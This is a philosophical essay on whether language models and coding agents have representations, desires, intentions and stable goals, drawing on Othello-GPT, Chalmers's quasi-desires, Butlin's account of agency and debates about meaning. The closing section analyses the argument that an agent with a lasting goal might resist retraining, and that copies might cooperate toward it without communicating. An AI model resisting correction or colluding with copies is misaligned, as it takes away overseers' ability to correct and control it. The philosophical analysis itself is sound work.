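Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data did not include the rules or mention a board. The model still usually produced legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. Probes could identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. For the other conditions, Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that models' outputs depend on such internal states, that models can reason effectively about the world,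 and that their representations of colours and directions have the right structure. Training provides the selection that the conditions also require. They conclude that language models represent the world, and the evidence for this is strong.

Having desires requires more than keeping track of things, because a system can track a game board without trying to win. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of desire also requires stable dispositions to act. A language model meets this requirement if its outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that it is promoting a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave open whether the models have desires.

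They also tend to ask about representation in the language model and about action in the chatbot built from it. This is a sensible division. In the bug example, the weights contain general knowledge of sales tax, but a tendency to correct this website appears only once the model has a prompt and a way to edit the code. An agent that keeps working for hours despite failed tests has a more stable disposition than a chatbot giving one answer. But that stability lasts only as long as the task, and models that take over another agent's work sometimes continue its mistakes and neglect their own instructions.

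### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to discuss what models want without first settling whether they have minds. A system has a *quasi-desire* for something if an appropriate interpretation of its behaviour treats it as desiring that thing. Interpretivists use the same test for real desires, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and takes no position on whether a quasi-desire is a desire. He accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has a quasi-desire to cover the floor.

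He attributes quasi-desires to a *thread*, a series of stretches of computation, each of which takes over the conversation's memory from the one before. Unlike Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance, a thread can survive a change of model. The coding agent's thread starts with the programmer's request. The copy has its own thread because it received an instruction, not the conversation so far. If the scaffold had sent it the whole conversation, the thread would have split in two, and both branches would have begun with a quasi-desire to fix the bug. It is less clear whether the same thread continues the next morning, when only a short note carries over.

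One critic objects that the prefix "quasi-" makes these states sound like slightly weaker versions of human ones, when they differ from human states in ways that vary with the situation. Nobody would call rationalisation "quasi-rationality", because rationalisation imitates reasoning without serving the same purpose. Another critic points out that a single instruction to play a villain can immediately reverse a model's apparent values, and thinks it is misleading to call anything so easily reversed a psychological state.

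Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model can have many quasi-desires and still lack them in areas where its behaviour is too erratic to interpret. This seems right for the coding agent. While it works on the website, we can predict that it will investigate a failed test by saying that it wants the tax to be correct, without settling whether it really has desires. But the objection is a good warning against extending this interpretation beyond the current thread. If a person wanted the tax to be correct, we'd expect them to mention a similar error they saw in another program next week. The model's quasi-desire gives us no reason to expect this of it, because the thread will have ended.

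People may also start to use "quasi-desire" to mean a desire that isn't real. Chalmers's definition doesn't imply that quasi-desires are unreal, and anyone who thinks they are needs a separate argument.

### Learning what works

Butlin sets a higher standard than interpretability. In *The agency in language agents*, he asks whether language agents (language models with scaffolds) are agents at all. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the worry is that they choose their outputs by querying a language model. Butlin's criterion, which he had earlier used to separate reinforcement learners from image classifiers, is sensitivity to instrumental value. The system must be able to use information about its goals to change itself in ways that make it more likely to reach them over several steps. An improvement doesn't count if it comes entirely from the designer's knowledge or from one lucky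 change.

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides about the paper, gives his verdicts on four kinds of system:

| System | Is it an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot without any fine-tuning | Borderline | It depends how systematically the model learns within a conversation |
| A chatbot trained on human ratings | Yes, with a reservation | Training made it sensitive to which tokens lead to good replies, but not to how whole conversations turn out |
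| The characters in Smallville, a simulated town | Yes | Each has a memory, a list of goals and a way to draw lessons from what has happened |
| Reflexion, an agent that evaluates its own attempts | Clearly yes | Its designers built it to find out what works and use that information |

The coding agent should pass as well. If a test fails because the agent rounded the price too early, it can record this in its notes and round later next time. The model's weights don't change when it does this, so the learner is the conversation, or the larger system that includes the notes.

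Butlin argues that an agent can have goals without having desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good about having them on. For Butlin, a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and it is an open empirical question whether language models have learned to reason practically or only to imitate people who do. He also requires that the system acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. The Smallville characters don't meet this requirement because their designers fixed their goals, and although the characters reflect on their memories, they never consider whether to keep a goal.

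In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue, to the contrary, that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost every theory they consider, so anyone who adds a further condition has to justify it independently. The extra conditions may seem unnecessary for predicting behaviour, since we know what the man will do when he sees a radio. But whether an agent meets them affects how easily it can lose a goal. If the programmer deletes the line about refunds from the agent's notes, the agent may have no other goal that would lead it to put the line back.

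Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have their own restriction, which is that a thing has no mental states if another thing's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes puppets, and they think it also excludes Microsoft, because the company acts through its employees. By the same reasoning, the coding agent and its copy might each have goals while the system containing them has none.

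### Do models intend anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else takes her to mean the baseball bat, but most people would judge her statement false because she meant the animal. Her intention determined what "bat" meant.

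They argue that a language model can't have intentions like Sita's. Software converts text into numbered tokens before a model processes it, and "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training teaches the model only to predict tokens. When someone asks Sita for directions, she remembers the subway and wants to answer truthfully, whereas the model calculates how likely each token is to come next and picks one partly at random. They say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the missing token.

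The point about tokens is weak because the numbers are only the starting point. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates a token's activations using the tokens around it, so the network can treat "bat" differently in a sentence about caves than in one about baseball. Othello-GPT learned only to continue lists of moves but still came to represent a board, so we can't simply infer what a model represents from what it was trained to do. When the coding agent writes a new function, there is no missing token to predict. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for code that passes tests, whether or not anyone had written that code before.

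A different reply, from *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), is that language models can use new names for new things, which would be easy to explain if they had beliefs, desires and intentions. The coding agent, for example, might name its new function and then use the name correctly for the rest of the job. This is harder to explain if the model only repeats other people's meanings, though it isn't proof that the model has such states.

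Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right about meaning, the coding agent could still have a goal in the sense of an outcome it tends to bring about. Its report that the bug is gone might, strictly speaking, mean nothing, but its fix would still stop customers from paying the tax twice.

### Fixed in what?

Whether the coding agent's goal is fixed depends on where the goal is. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman describe a chatbot's desires as a mixture of the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that training tries to instil and whatever the prompt adds. The values from training could last as long as the weights, while the prompt's goals may last for only one conversation. If training ever removed all the other characters a model can play, the assistant's goals and the model's would be the same. At present, a conversation can push some models out of the assistant's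 character.

Whether a goal belongs to a single conversation or to the weights matters for the argument that agents will protect their goals. A conversation whose only goal is to correct some tax calculations has no reason to resist a retraining planned for next month, just like the robot that cares only about today's parcels. If the weights contained a lasting goal about the world, every conversation might have a reason to resist, because without the retraining, later conversations would keep pursuing the same outcome. An agent and its copy might also cooperate towards that outcome without communicating.

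A goal in the scaffold can last without any continuing mind to pursue it. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) argues that language-model agents lack a stable identity and continuity even when they have external memory. But if the company replaced the model overnight, the new one would still find the note about refunds in its prompt and probably start work on them. For the same reason, retraining a model won't remove a harmful goal stored in a file that its replacement will read.
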